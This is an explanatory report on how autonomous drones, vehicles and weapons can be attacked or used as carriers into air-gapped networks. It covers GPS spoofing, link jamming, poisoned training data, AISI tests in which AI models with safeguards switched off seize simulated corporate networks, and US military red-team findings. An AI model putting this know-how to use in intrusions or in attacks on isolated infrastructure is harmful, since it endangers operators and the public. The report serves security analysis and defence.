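# Cyber Attacks on Autonomous Weapons and Vehicles, and Their Use to Reach Air-Gapped Networks

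## How autonomous vehicles work as computers, and what an air gap is

An autonomous vehicle travels by air, land or sea and carries out at least part of its task without a human steering it. Examples include delivery drones, driverless taxis and uncrewed survey boats. Some autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention, are also autonomous vehicles. Each of these machines is a set of computers with motors, sensors and radios attached, so attackers can try the same things against it as against any other computer, such as feeding it false data, taking over its controls or copying its stored data.

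A second risk is that attackers could use a vehicle to reach other computers. Armed forces, power companies and many other organisations keep their most sensitive machines on networks with no connection to the internet. A vehicle that moves between the outside world and such a network could bring malicious code with it, or carry a hacking device within radio range of the building.

A system's attack surface is all the points at which an outsider can feed data or signals into it or take data out. This definition paraphrases the *attack surface* entry in the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. One of the entry's wordings comes from *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018), a study of American weapons by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress. GAO found that computers run nearly every function of a modern weapon, from the oxygen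 supply in an aircraft to the interception of missiles. It also cited a rule from the Pentagon's testing office, which treats any exchange of information as a potential access point. Because real designs are secret, GAO illustrated the rule with an invented aircraft. Lawfare's *Summary* of the study counts 12 kinds of vulnerable software in this example, including software for maintenance, collision avoidance and targeting. The rule helps engineers list entry points but doesn't measure how hard each one would be to use.

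### One mission, stage by stage

*SoK*, a survey of drone security (Nassi, Shabtai and colleagues, 2019), describes the equipment on commercial drones, such as a ten-kilogram drone that a power company might send to photograph a substation. A military aircraft works in broadly the same way, with more expensive parts.

People plan, command and monitor an uncrewed vehicle from a control station, which consists of computers and radios. The station may be a smartphone for a small drone, while one for a large military drone can fill a room. To plan a mission, the crew draws a route and sets the heights. An attacker's entry point at this stage is the station, which is usually an ordinary computer with the same weaknesses as any other. Anyone who can change the plan there does not need to touch the drone.

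Next, the crew loads the route, maps and any new software by cable, memory card or radio. An attacker can get in through these files or whatever carries them. Even a drone that never connects to the internet receives files from machines that do.

The drone and its control station connect by radio at launch. According to Nassi and colleagues, cheap models create a small Wi-Fi network with no internet access, which the pilot's phone joins. If the drone does not properly check which device is joining during this pairing process, it may accept an attacker's transmitter as the pilot's.

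Once airborne, the drone depends on its sensors. Accelerometers, gyroscopes and magnetometers keep it stable, a barometer measures its height, and cameras or ultrasonic sensors help it avoid obstacles. Each sensor turns a physical effect into numbers, and the flight computer works only from those numbers, so light, sound and magnetic fields are also part of the attack surface. Some drones even accept hand gestures in front of the camera as flying commands.

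The drone navigates by GPS, whose signals are very faint by the time they reach the ground. An attacker can jam these signals by drowning them out with noise, or spoof them by sending false ones that the receiver accepts as real. A spoofed drone calculates the wrong position without any sign of a fault.

The command link consists of an uplink and a downlink. The uplink carries the pilot's joystick movements to the drone as digital commands, which are normally encrypted. The downlink brings back live video and carries far more data. Interfering with the uplink threatens control of the drone, and eavesdropping on the downlink reveals what its camera sees. The downlink also gives attackers a way into the control station, because the station's software has to decode whatever arrives.

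If the link to the pilot fails, most commercial drones use GPS to return to a preset home position and land there. This safety feature also means that an outsider who can break the link can choose when the drone stops taking its pilot's commands and starts relying on satellite signals and a stored position. An attacker could then target either of these during the return.

After landing, the crew downloads the photographs and flight logs, and the entry point for an attack is now the computer that reads the memory card. If the company wants the pictures on an isolated network, the card or a copy of its contents has to go there too.

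Maintenance is the last stage and gives the deepest access to the aircraft. A technician plugs in a laptop, reads the fault records, swaps parts and installs new firmware, the software built into a device. An attacker could get in through the laptop, the update or the spare parts, some of which come from suppliers the power company has never met. Malicious firmware could stay in place for every later flight.

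Much of this exposure arises on the ground, during planning, loading, download and maintenance. These tasks use fairly ordinary computers, which an attacker can reach without an antenna.

### Remote control, automation and autonomy

How much each entry point matters depends on who or what is steering. Under remote control, a person flies the drone and it carries out each command. An automated drone follows instructions fixed in advance, such as a series of map points or an order to return home if the link fails. "Autonomy" is a looser term, but it usually means that software uses sensor data to choose between actions in situations that nobody listed beforehand.

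There is no sharp line between automation and autonomy. Nassi and colleagues describe the "follow me" function found on many drones. The operator chooses whom to follow by marking a moving person on the screen. Image-recognition software then determines, frame by frame, where that person is and how the drone should fly to stay with them. A single flight can include a manual take-off, an automated route and a period of following someone in this way.

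The term "autonomous vehicle", as defined above, includes machines that only follow a stored route. "Autonomous weapon" is a narrower term that depends on whether the machine chooses and attacks its target by itself. An explosive drone that a pilot steers into its target by video is not an autonomous weapon, even if it holds its own altitude.

An aircraft depends on different inputs in each control mode. A pilot flying by remote control can do little without the radio link. Automated flight can manage without the link but depends on satellite signals and the stored plan. Autonomous flight relies more on the sensors and on software installed before take-off.

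### Why organisations isolate networks, and what counts as an air gap

Militaries isolate networks mainly to protect secrets, because they assume a patient attacker will eventually get into anything connected to the internet. Utilities worry more about damage. Their plants run on operational technology (OT), the computers that control pumps, valves, switches and other physical equipment. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, which Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) issued in 2026 with agencies from six other countries, warns that an intrusion into such systems can injure people, harm the environment or interrupt an essential service. Much of the equipment is so old that its makers no longer fix its security flaws, and it is hard to update or replace, so operators have to rely mainly on the boundary around the network to protect it. The security company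 ESET (2021) lists pipelines, power grids and voting systems among the usual candidates for isolation.

*Maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, government guidance for the same operators, describes how links to office systems, suppliers and cloud services have reduced the traditional isolation of OT systems.

In the strict sense, an air-gapped network has no wired or wireless connection to any less trusted network. *Internet Security Glossary, Version 2* (Shirey, 2007), a standard reference for internet engineers, defines an air gap as an interface between two systems that have no physical connection, where data crosses only by hand, under human control. In its example, a person carries a disk between two computers on opposite sides of a room.

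The second condition should rule out a radio link, whether or not it counts as a physical connection, since a working link moves data without anyone carrying it. But in 2022 members of the CA/Browser Forum, a standards group of browser makers and companies that issue website security certificates, found the wording unclear enough to consider adding "or wirelessly". In *Definition of "Air Gapped"*, a message to the group from the browser company Opera, Josefowitz (2022) asked for a stricter rule, under which crossing the gap would require physical tampering that leaves evidence, such as a cable where there should be none. Josefowitz was concerned that people might otherwise think they could rule out wireless connections by logical means alone, for instance by switching off a radio in software.

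A closed network has no connection to the internet but, unlike an air-gapped network, may use its own radio links. A military field radio network can be closed, and so can a water company's radio links to its pumping stations. The power company's drone and the phone used to fly it are a very small example.

This difference largely determines what an attacker can do from a passing drone. NCSC points out that a wireless network extends beyond the site fence, so guards and gates cannot protect it. If the network is badly configured, outsiders can easily capture its traffic and may be able to insert their own. NCSC adds that an unsecured radio link can be part of the network's edge even when it is missing from the owner's network diagrams. A closed network may therefore have a receiver that accepts signals from an attacker's nearby antenna. An air-gapped network has no such receiver, so the antenna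 is of little use until someone has put malicious code or hardware inside.

People often use "air-gapped network" and "closed network" interchangeably. Even GAO described "air gapped" weapon systems as ones that do not connect directly to the internet, which is also true of closed networks. If an aircraft enters a network through that network's own radio links, the network is closed, even if an article calls it air-gapped. "Isolated network" covers both kinds and is the safer term when a source doesn't specify which it means.

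Data still moves in and out of isolated networks. NIST's *Reducing the Cybersecurity Risks of Portable Storage Media in OT Environments* (2025) gives two routine reasons for carrying files across. A device on the network may need new firmware, or engineers elsewhere may need its logs to diagnose a fault. Staff carry the files on removable media, mostly USB sticks but also portable drives and discs. A military network that holds mission plans likewise needs updated maps and software from outside.

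Some organisations install a controlled gateway instead. A data diode is hardware that lets data pass in one direction only, so a plant can send out readings while nothing comes back along the same path. A cross-domain solution allows traffic both ways and checks it at the boundary, partly in hardware. NCSC cautions that a diode guarantees only the direction of the data, so one that points inwards will deliver malicious files as well as harmless ones. A network with such a gateway is no longer air-gapped by Shirey's definition, because data crosses without a person carrying it.

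### Target and carrier

A vehicle can be a target or a carrier in a cyber attack. An attacker may want to control, deceive or disable a target, or copy data from it. A carrier brings malicious code or a hacking device to an isolated network, or close to one. That code or device is the cyber payload, as distinct from the drone's ordinary payload of cargo, sensors or explosives. Nassi and colleagues have a table that sorts malicious uses of drones by aircraft size. Some entries, such as a bomb and radioactive sand, are ordinary payloads. Radio equipment for intercepting mobile-phone traffic is a hacking device, but it doesn't fully fit the carrier role because a phone network is not really isolated. The closest entry to that role is using a drone to set up a covert channel, which sends signals through a physical effect not meant for communication, such as a blinking light.

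There are two kinds of carrier. An attacker can fly their own drone to the site with a device on board, or infect a drone that belongs to the victim, whose staff carry the code indoors on a memory card after the flight. The victim's drone is first a target and becomes a carrier at the download stage of the mission. The two kinds need quite different precautions, because a fence and a radar might stop the attacker's drone but would not stop the victim's.

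### The three tasks of an attack on an isolated network

To attack an isolated network, someone has to get code or commands into it, which is called infiltration. The code then has to run without a live operator, because nobody outside can see the results and send the next instruction. If the aim is spying, the attacker also has to get data out, which is called exfiltration.

Known malware shows why the middle task deserves separate attention. ESET (2021) compared the 17 sets of malicious tools then known to target air-gapped networks, all of which used USB drives to cross the gap. About half could only send data out. Attackers could not update or redirect this code once it was inside, so its makers had to set its tasks in advance, usually exploring the system and stealing files. The rest could also receive commands, but only when somebody plugged in a USB drive carrying them, and most of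 the tools understood only a few simple commands. The true number of tools may well be higher, because ESET could count only those that investigators had found and published, and air-gapped computers send no reports to security companies.

In a minority of the 17 cases, the attack used no internet-connected computer, and ESET inferred that someone on site had prepared the drive, started the malware or collected the results. A drone could do only some of that work. It can carry a USB stick to a rooftop, but someone still has to plug it in. A drone could do more against a closed network with a weak radio link, since a relay hovering within range might give the attacker a live connection until the battery ran out, largely removing the second task.

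Not every attack needs all three tasks. Sabotage can succeed with only the first two, as it did with Stuxnet, the malware that damaged uranium centrifuges in Iran. Experiments with covert channels often test only the third. The researchers place their own code on the computer, then show that a camera or antenna outside can pick up its signals. These experiments are good evidence that data can get out, but they don't test whether an attacker could get in. Likewise, any claim that a drone can "hack an air-gapped network" is supported only as far as somebody has carried out these tasks on a network that really was air-gapped.

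## The arguments over whether autonomy makes a vehicle easier to attack

An autonomous vehicle gives software some of the work that a pilot or driver would otherwise do. Most writing on whether this helps attackers is argument, with few experiments behind it. In 2017 the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) published an early argument that it does, Vignard's *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies*. Diplomats were then discussing autonomous weapons in one UN forum and cyber operations in another, with almost no overlap between the experts. Vignard objected that the weapons talks concentrated on the physical machine and neglected its software. The paper contains no case of an attack on an autonomous weapon. Vignard reasons from flaws in ordinary computers and older weapons, so each step of the argument depends on how well the comparison holds.

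### More code and more sensors

An autonomous machine needs better sensors, more processing power and more capable software than a remotely controlled one. Vignard holds that an attacker can manipulate anything that runs on software, and quotes the autonomous-weapons researcher Paul Scharre, who argued that greater complexity can make flaws harder to find and correct. On this view, programmers have more opportunities to make mistakes in an autonomous system, and testers are less likely to catch them.

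Sensors also let an attacker mislead the machine without breaking into it. Someone might alter a stop sign so that a car's image-recognition software classifies it as a speed limit sign. Researchers have since tried this kind of attack on real vehicles. Vignard worries that an enemy could cause a weapon to misidentify its targets in the same way.

The usual reply is that a flaw matters only if an outsider can reach it. In *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems*, an opinion article, the security researcher Olejnik accepts that weapons almost certainly contain serious flaws but thinks that getting access to them is hard. Olejnik cites a study from Saint-Cyr, the French military academy, which found that weapons offer attackers few openings because they have few connections and use unusual technology. This argument is reasonable for a guided missile but much weaker for a driverless taxi,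 which has a permanent mobile-phone connection and shares many components with other cars.

Autonomy can also remove code. An aircraft that navigates by itself may not need to send live video to a pilot, and without that downlink an attacker has one fewer route into the control station. More autonomy therefore does not always mean a larger attack surface, because the size depends on the vehicle's design.

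Defenders can use automation too. Vignard mentions Mayhem, a program that won a 2016 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, for software that finds and repairs flaws by itself. The Pentagon then hired Mayhem's makers to look for coding errors in the American military's programs. An army that owns the source code can test it for years before deployment. If it does, it starts with an advantage over an enemy who has only a captured vehicle.

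### One flaw across a whole fleet

Copies of a program all make the same mistake, unlike human crews, whose mistakes vary. Vignard therefore warns that a single software flaw may exist in every weapon of a class.

Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025), in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, a paper from the American research organisation RAND, extend the point to civilian cars, drones and household robots. They suggest that an attacker who found a flaw common to many robots could turn them all against their owners, and that a single software update might be enough to put millions of machines under hostile control. In their main scenario, hijacked drones and vehicles carry explosives to fuel tanks near the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while others block the roads and railways. The scenario is meant as a warning about the future and assumes AI that can match a person at any intellectual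 task. They think manufacturers and owners could reduce the danger by properly applying existing good practice for computer-controlled machines.

The obvious remedy is to buy vehicles with several different software designs. Suppose an army owns 1,000 vehicles, and each software design has a 5% chance of containing a flaw that lets an enemy disable every vehicle running it. If all the vehicles run one design, the army has a 5% chance of losing all of them and a 95% chance of losing none.

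Now suppose the army buys 20 designs, with 50 vehicles of each, and the flaws are independent, so that a flaw in one design makes a flaw in another no more likely. The chance that all 20 designs are sound is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of losing at least one group of 50 is about 64%. The chance of losing every group is 0.05^20, which is less than one in a trillion trillion.

| Invented fleet of 1,000 vehicles | One design | 20 independent designs |
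|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing any vehicles | 5% | about 64% |
| Chance of losing 250 or more | 5% | about 0.3% |
| Chance of losing all 1,000 | 5% | almost zero |
| Expected loss | 50 vehicles | 50 vehicles |

The average loss over many such fleets is the same in both cases. Diversity replaces a rare disaster with frequent smaller losses, and owners could reasonably disagree about which is worse. An army that will need most of its vehicles on one day has good reason to fear total loss. A taxi company might feel that even one hijacked group of cars would ruin it, and could sensibly choose a single design and spend its whole security budget on checking it.

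Independence is also hard to achieve. If two percentage points of each design's 5% risk come from a navigation component that all 20 designs share, the chance of losing the whole fleet rises back to 2%, and buying more designs does not lower it. A shared update server creates the same problem even if the vehicles have no code in common, because an attacker who controls the server could send each design its own malicious update.

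Diversity has other drawbacks. If splitting the army's testing budget 20 ways raises the chance of a flaw in each design to 10%, the expected loss doubles to 100 vehicles. Vignard adds that checking whether different systems work together is slow and expensive, and that programs can interact in ways nobody planned. In one case, two booksellers on an online marketplace used automatic pricing programs that worked as designed but kept reacting to each other, until a biology textbook that normally sold for less than $40 was priced at more than $23 million. Vignard fears that an enemy could deliberately set off a similar spiral between military systems.

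Vignard notes that piloted aircraft of the same type also share software, so none of this is unique to autonomy. But Vignard says a shared flaw in an autonomous weapon may go unnoticed for longer because the operators are further away from it.

### Long missions with nobody watching

An uncrewed vehicle can stay out for longer than a crew could bear, sometimes without contact. Vignard argues that this gives an enemy more time to find a flaw and use it undetected. The paper compares this with Heartbleed, a flaw that was present in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before anyone discovered it. DARPA cited an estimate that such flaws last ten months on average before someone finds and fixes them. Vignard asks whether the owner of a distant vehicle, on learning of a flaw in it, could repair it remotely, call the vehicle back or at least shut it down safely.

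Even an operator who is watching may miss signs of tampering. Machine-learning systems sometimes find good solutions that surprise people, as AlphaGo did in 2016 when it beat a champion at the board game Go with a move that experts called "non-human". Vignard points out that operators who get used to such surprises can no longer treat odd behaviour as a sign of tampering.

This argument can be partly answered, because a vehicle that is out of contact with its owner may also be out of contact with its attacker. An attacker who finds a flaw in a captured copy must still deliver something to the vehicle at sea or in the air, and a flaw that requires a maintenance cable is useless at that distance. Long deployment matters most where the attacker can work through a sensor or receiver that stays on, or has planted code before departure. Vignard raises this last possibility, describing hidden code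 that lies dormant inside a weapon and activates without warning.

People who make this argument also overestimate how reliable pilots are as a safeguard. A remote pilot sees only what the aircraft sends back, which may include a spoofed position. A live connection also doesn't guarantee quick repairs. Olejnik repeats GAO's remark that a faulty patch for an email system is an inconvenience, whereas one for an aircraft or missile could be catastrophic. Engineers therefore have to test each patch carefully, and the flaw remains in the meantime.

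### Poisoned training data and parts of unknown origin

Software that recognises objects learns from large sets of examples, called training data. Vignard lists tampering with this data as one way to subvert an autonomous weapon. An attacker who could add or change examples might teach the program to misidentify one kind of vehicle or building. Inspectors would have trouble finding the fault, because no line of code would be wrong. Image recognition usually relies on neural networks, and Vignard wrote in 2017 that nobody could verify that a system based on them would perform as its buyers wanted.

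This premise depends on autonomy more than the others do, since a drone whose pilot does all the recognition has no such training data to poison. But the attacker needs access to the data or its sources, often years ahead, and has to hope that the effect survives later training and testing. Vignard gives no example of this attack succeeding against a weapon.

The origin of parts is a more familiar problem. Armed forces increasingly adopt civilian technology, and Vignard warns that they then have to add security to components that weren't designed for war. A part may contain a deliberate back door or a mistake. Vermeer and colleagues are particularly concerned about China, home to many of the leading makers of humanoid robots. They argue that if Chinese firms became the main suppliers to the United States, China could gain a means of large-scale spying and sabotage.

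Some evidence suggests that attackers have tried this against weapons. Olejnik quotes the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, on "instances that may have been unsuccessful attacks on critical weapons systems via malicious insertion", but calls the cases unconfirmed. They also concern weapons in general, not autonomous ones specifically. Piloted aircraft contain electronics from outside suppliers too, so autonomy adds to this risk only to the extent that it requires more parts, or parts that the buyer cannot get from a trusted supplier. A domestic supplier removes the worry about a foreign government's orders but can still make mistakes.

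### What a vehicle gains by not needing a radio link

Some people think the threat of jamming is a reason to build more autonomous weapons, because they would make an arsenal more resilient. This is the main argument on the other side, but it appears in Vignard's paper only as a footnote.

An enemy with a strong enough transmitter can jam a remote pilot's command link without finding a flaw in the aircraft's software or knowing anything about it. An enemy who can imitate the pilot's signals may be able to take over the aircraft. If the aircraft can finish its task alone, jamming the link no longer stops it, and there may be no pilot's signals to imitate.

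Dependence on radio links can also be a shared flaw. In the invented example, 20 software designs protected the army from losing everything at once. But if all 20 depended on radio links in the same band, one type of jammer could stop every vehicle within its range. Links are also often cheaper to attack than software.

This gain is limited, however, because a vehicle that does not need a link may still have one. Driverless cars receive updates, and a military drone may keep a receiver so that its operators can cancel an attack. The receiver is an entry point whenever it is on. Removing it closes that entry point but leaves the owner unable to recall the vehicle or repair a flaw remotely, a problem Vignard feared on long missions. Designers can compromise, for example with a receiver that accepts only a few authenticated commands, but this leaves some exposure to attack and limits what the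 owner can do.

An enemy can still jam or spoof the satellite signals that many self-steering vehicles use. A pilot can also avoid radio jamming without handing over control, by steering a drone through an optical fibre that it trails. The case for autonomy is strongest where a fibre would be too short or would snag, or where one person has to manage many vehicles.

Autonomy changes who is best placed to attack. A soldier with a jammer has less chance against a vehicle that flies itself and does not rely on satellites. But an intelligence service that can reach the software, training data or parts a year before launch has a better chance than before, because more of the vehicle's behaviour is fixed by then and fewer people can correct it later.

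### AI that attacks networks unaided

A separate argument is that AI could make isolation less effective at protecting a network that attackers might reach through a vehicle. Malicious code on an isolated network has to work without a live operator, which would be easier if the code could explore the network, find new flaws and choose its next step by itself. The argument holds only if AI can do all of this from inside the network.

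LameHug, an early attempt to combine malware with AI, could do very little on a computer with no outside connection. Ukraine's computer emergency team described the program, which its operators spread by email, in July 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *MITRE*, an interview with researchers at the American non-profit organisation of that name, explains that LameHug carried descriptions of its tasks in ordinary language and sent them to an AI model on the internet, which wrote the commands to run. This helped it get past scanners that look for malicious code. Gianpaolo Russo of MITRE called the operation "fairly primitive" but expected later attacks to use AI agents that reason for themselves and do not depend on a single communications path.

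AI has quickly become better at cyber attacks. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks built for practice attacks. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a 32-step attack on a simulated company, a task that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of the model later succeeded in 6 of 10 and completed a second range that no model had solved before. Both networks were small and undefended, and the models started with access to them.

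AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) describes a much harder test. Zero Energy simulates the network of a company doing sensitive research. The network has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*, experts spent five months designing, building and securing it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the target systems in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs it completed. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

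Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the researchers gave the models only a goal, and that the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. The typical GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, and no human or AI defenders responded to the attack. Some built-in Windows protections were also off because they did not work well in the simulation.

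The models also began closer to their goal than AISI had planned, because a router error let them reach internal services directly, although they had no passwords. Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, quotes AISI's description of this as a position of "assumed compromise". AISI ran the tests with the internet off, so the models did not need outside websites to find their way through. But they could send commands into the simulated network and read the results for as long as they liked. This gave the network a live operator, which an air gap is meant to prevent. The test therefore provides little evidence about infiltration, and none about whether an AI could carry on after losing contact with the outside.

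It is more informative about what could happen once an AI is inside an isolated network. AISI cautions that most organisations use cloud services and that a network housed entirely on its owner's premises is now unusual, but isolated networks are normally housed that way. Zero Energy's software also lacked the latest security fixes, as software on isolated networks often does. However, its targets were Windows computers, and success there does not establish that the same models could attack the unusual equipment in a weapon or a power plant.

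A drone could relay an outside AI's commands to a closed network only while its battery lasted. Even the quick run that Fakti.bg reports took 5 hours and 18 minutes, far longer than a small battery-powered drone can usually fly.

To use an AI model inside an air-gapped network, an attacker would have to bring the whole model in. That rules out Astra, which OpenAI does not release for others to copy. The attacker would need an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. In 2026 AISI found that such models trailed the leading ones by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025, but cautioned that this finding could not be used to predict whether they would match the most recent jumps. Fakti.bg reports that AISI thinks comparable abilities may appear in open-weight models in 2027. The attacker would also need a computer powerful enough to run the model. LameHug's model had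 32 billion parameters, the learned numbers that make up a model. It would fit on a USB stick but run very slowly on an ordinary office computer. Some isolated networks include powerful AI servers, so this obstacle varies.

AI can also weaken isolation in a simpler way, without running inside the network. An attacker who has bought or stolen a copy of the target's equipment can have an AI search it for flaws, then carry the finished attack code across the gap by older methods. The same approach would work on a captured drone, and it could weaken the protection that Olejnik sees in unusual technology.

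Current models' ability to do this is less certain than the Zero Energy scores suggest. OpenAI rates a model's cyber ability as "Critical" if, for example, the model can produce working attacks on previously unknown flaws in many hardened real systems without human help. GPT-6 Astra did well enough in OpenAI's early tests that the company could not rule out this rating. The security company Irregular tested Astra in September, and its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model consistently found and used serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. Astra scored 52% for evading detection, compared with 51% for its predecessor. AISI's and Irregular's results can both be right, since "hardened" covers a wide range and AISI's network had an accidental opening.

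Real attacks have so far been less inventive. NCSC has reported a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Cyber Attack Raises AI Threat Fears*, NCSC found that the recent activity involved internet-facing systems and exploited known weaknesses. The attacks changed in speed, persistence and cost.

*A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), a post by NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, responds to the Zero Energy results. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Haigh warned against reading the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He advises cutting internet access for systems that do not need it, and taking old systems offline if their owners cannot scan, patch or monitor them properly.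 NCSC evidently still regards disconnection as a useful defence against AI. Haigh also wants organisations to deal with flaws in connected systems within hours. Staff who carry updates by hand to an isolated network, or wait for a vehicle to return from a long mission, would find that pace very hard to match.

AISI plans to strengthen the network isolation in the next version of Zero Energy and to run separate tests that start models outside and inside the network. The tests from outside should give better evidence about whether a model can gain access to the network. Their results will apply to air-gapped networks only if AISI also cuts the connection between the model and its target.

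## What government testers found in weapon systems

The American military employs hackers to attack its own weapons, usually before they enter service. These tests are better evidence about weapons than Vignard and Olejnik's arguments, because the hackers attack real equipment. But the Pentagon keeps most of the details secret.

### How a military cyber test works

Each branch of the US armed forces has an organisation that tests new weapons. In the cyber part of a test, a red team of government hackers plays the enemy. The office of the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which published the *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), supervises this work. It approves test plans for the most important programmes, often sends observers, and gives Congress its own verdict on each weapon.

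A full cyber test has two stages. In the first, testers work openly with the weapon's developers to look for weaknesses in it. In the second, a red team attacks while a military crew tries to carry out its mission. The Navy's LRASM, an anti-ship missile that uses its own sensors to locate and identify its target, went through the first stage in May 2025, and DOT&E expected the second by the end of that year. The Navy had put this version into service in November 2023.

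An attacker's starting position matters a great deal, and GAO's 2018 review lists the three categories the Pentagon uses to describe it. An insider has a password and physical access to at least part of the system. A near-sider, such as a visitor on a tour of a Navy ship, has physical access but no password. A remote user has neither. Testers may also receive documents about the weapon's design, which a real attacker would have to steal.

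Testers measure whether they can get into a weapon system and whether its crew notices the attack, responds to it and restores the system. If the crew doesn't notice, the testers reveal the attack so that they can still judge the response. The final verdict is whether the weapon is "survivable", meaning that it can keep performing its critical tasks under attack. A weapon can therefore pass even if the red team found some flaws.

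Public reports leave out most of this detail. GAO did not name the weapons whose test reports it read, made some examples deliberately vague, and offered Congress a classified briefing. Secrecy has a practical use because a published flaw could help an enemy until it is fixed. Officials from one programme told GAO that they were supposed to install security fixes within 21 days, but that fully testing a fix could take months. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking how serious a flaw was or whether anybody repaired it.

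### The tests of 2012 to 2017

GAO found that nearly all major weapons that went through operational testing between 2012 and 2017 had flaws that could endanger their missions. This testing comes late in development, when the design is largely complete but engineers can still fix problems before the weapon enters service.

In one test, two people gained access to a weapon system in an hour and full control within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals and could watch their screens in real time and manipulate the system. A third displayed a message telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams copied, changed or deleted data, and one of them downloaded 100 gigabytes.

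Much of this required little skill. Several weapons contained commercial or open-source software that still had its default password, which the testers looked up on the internet. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds. A Pentagon test official told GAO that such times are a poor measure of security, because a determined enemy could spend months or years on a weapon, and it would matter little whether a password took hours or days to break. The same caution applies to the widely cited hour and day, which show how little effort one intrusion took but not how secure weapons are in general.

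In several tests, the crews failed to recognize that they were under attack. One red team worked undetected for several weeks, and another went unnoticed even though it did not try to hide. On one system the intrusion alarm worked correctly, but it was always red, so the operators had learned to ignore it. When testers briefly disabled another system by restarting it, its operators did not suspect an attack because unexplained crashes were normal. These operators missed attacks on systems they were using, whereas Vignard feared that tampering with an autonomous weapon would go unnoticed because its operators were far away.

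Some flaws remained unfixed after testers found them. In one case the developers had corrected only 1 of 20 flaws from an earlier assessment, and a new test team used flaws from that assessment to take control of the system. Officials said that they had found a solution but that a contractor's error had kept it from being put in place.

Some weapons did better, including one that kept out remote users but failed to stop insiders and near-siders, who can physically reach the equipment. This matters for drones used as carriers because it suggests that defences against distant attackers may not work against someone close by. However, a drone hovering outside cannot reach the equipment as a near-sider can.

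### Were the tests realistic?

Many programme officials, including some whose weapons had never had a cyber test, told GAO that their weapons were secure. They pointed to the security measures they had installed and to the lack of a direct internet connection. The French study that Olejnik cites also relied on weapons having few connections. GAO answered that attackers can get in through less obvious routes, such as radio and radar receivers, and that red teams routinely defeated security measures that developers had set up badly.

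Officials whose weapons had failed objected, more convincingly, that the testers had received more information and access than an enemy would have. One office complained that a team had asked for details of the design. GAO reports that test organisations and the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, replied that a real enemy does not have a tester's short deadline or limited budget. They argued that the extra information and access make up for these limits and help testers imitate a moderately or highly capable attacker.

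This reply is convincing if the attacker is a rival state that can spend years stealing documents and studying a weapon, but less so if it is a small armed group, which might never reach the login screen. Weak passwords do not settle the question, because an attacker must reach that screen before guessing one.

The tests also had limits that made some flaws harder to find. Most lasted from a few days to a few weeks, and one team had only 41 hours. One weapon used its manufacturer's corporate network, which the testers were not allowed to attack. The teams generally did not test industrial control systems, which run equipment such as a ship's engines, and they did not look for counterfeit parts. GAO concluded that the Pentagon probably knew about only a fraction of the flaws in its weapons.

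These results are now mainly of historical interest. Until about 2014 the Pentagon paid little attention to cyber security when it bought weapons, and the systems in the review largely reflect that period. The Pentagon has since applied its cyber security rules to weapons and required designers to consider attacks from the start.

### Where things stood in 2025

In the year to September 2025, DOT&E assessed the survivability of 12 systems and found six survivable, two partly survivable and four not. Cyber weaknesses were the main reason for the poor ratings. Over the previous nine years, it had found 40 of 132 systems (30%) survivable.

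The rise from 30% to 50% is encouraging but weak evidence of progress. If each system had a 30% chance of passing, at least six of 12 would still pass about 12% of the time. The systems also differ from year to year, and survivability covers physical weapons and jamming as well as hacking.

DOT&E's Cyber Assessment Program supported more than 70 assessments of military networks, exercises and special projects that year. DOT&E reports that red teams are finding it harder to get into networks and stay there. This is a hopeful sign if defences have improved, but the red teams may instead have fallen behind, and DOT&E says they need more resources. It also wants testers with more expertise in AI, cloud computing and systems that exchange important data by radio. The lack of expertise in these radio systems also affects tests of drones.

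Crews may be getting better at noticing attacks. Navy ships reported more incidents during exercises when they had cyber defenders on board and responses prepared in advance. The exercises were less severe than a war would be, because commanders were wary of disrupting training and allowed only controlled, low-impact attacks.

The same programme sent teams to test the physical security of military sites nine times. The command responsible for American nuclear forces was among the hosts. At several sites, the teams found weaknesses that would let an intruder on the premises attack the computers. These tests resemble an attack on an isolated network more than most red-team work does, because they start with getting someone into the building. But they used human intruders rather than drones, and DOT&E does not say whether any of the networks were air-gapped.

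### Uncrewed systems

There is much less public evidence about uncrewed vehicles. The most autonomous example is the Army's air-launched effects programme, in which aircraft would release small drones to find targets, act as decoys, disrupt communications or attack. A swarm of these drones was supposed to divide tasks and carry out its mission without direct human intervention. The Army cancelled a demonstration planned for the summer of 2024 because the technology was not ready, then replaced the programme with one on an urgent purchasing track. DOT&E stopped overseeing the original programme in July 2025 and reports no cyber results for it.

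The Navy's uncrewed mine-hunting boats are further along. They operate from a type of small warship. The Navy postponed a cyber test of the ship and its mine-hunting equipment, planned for 2024, because it lacked what it needed for the test. A Navy red team examined one ship with the equipment on board, but DOT&E considered the test too narrow to support a verdict. The programme office has said it does not intend to carry out the full cyber evaluation. In June 2025 the Secretary of the Navy nevertheless certified that these ships, together with other equipment, could replace older minehunters in the Middle East.

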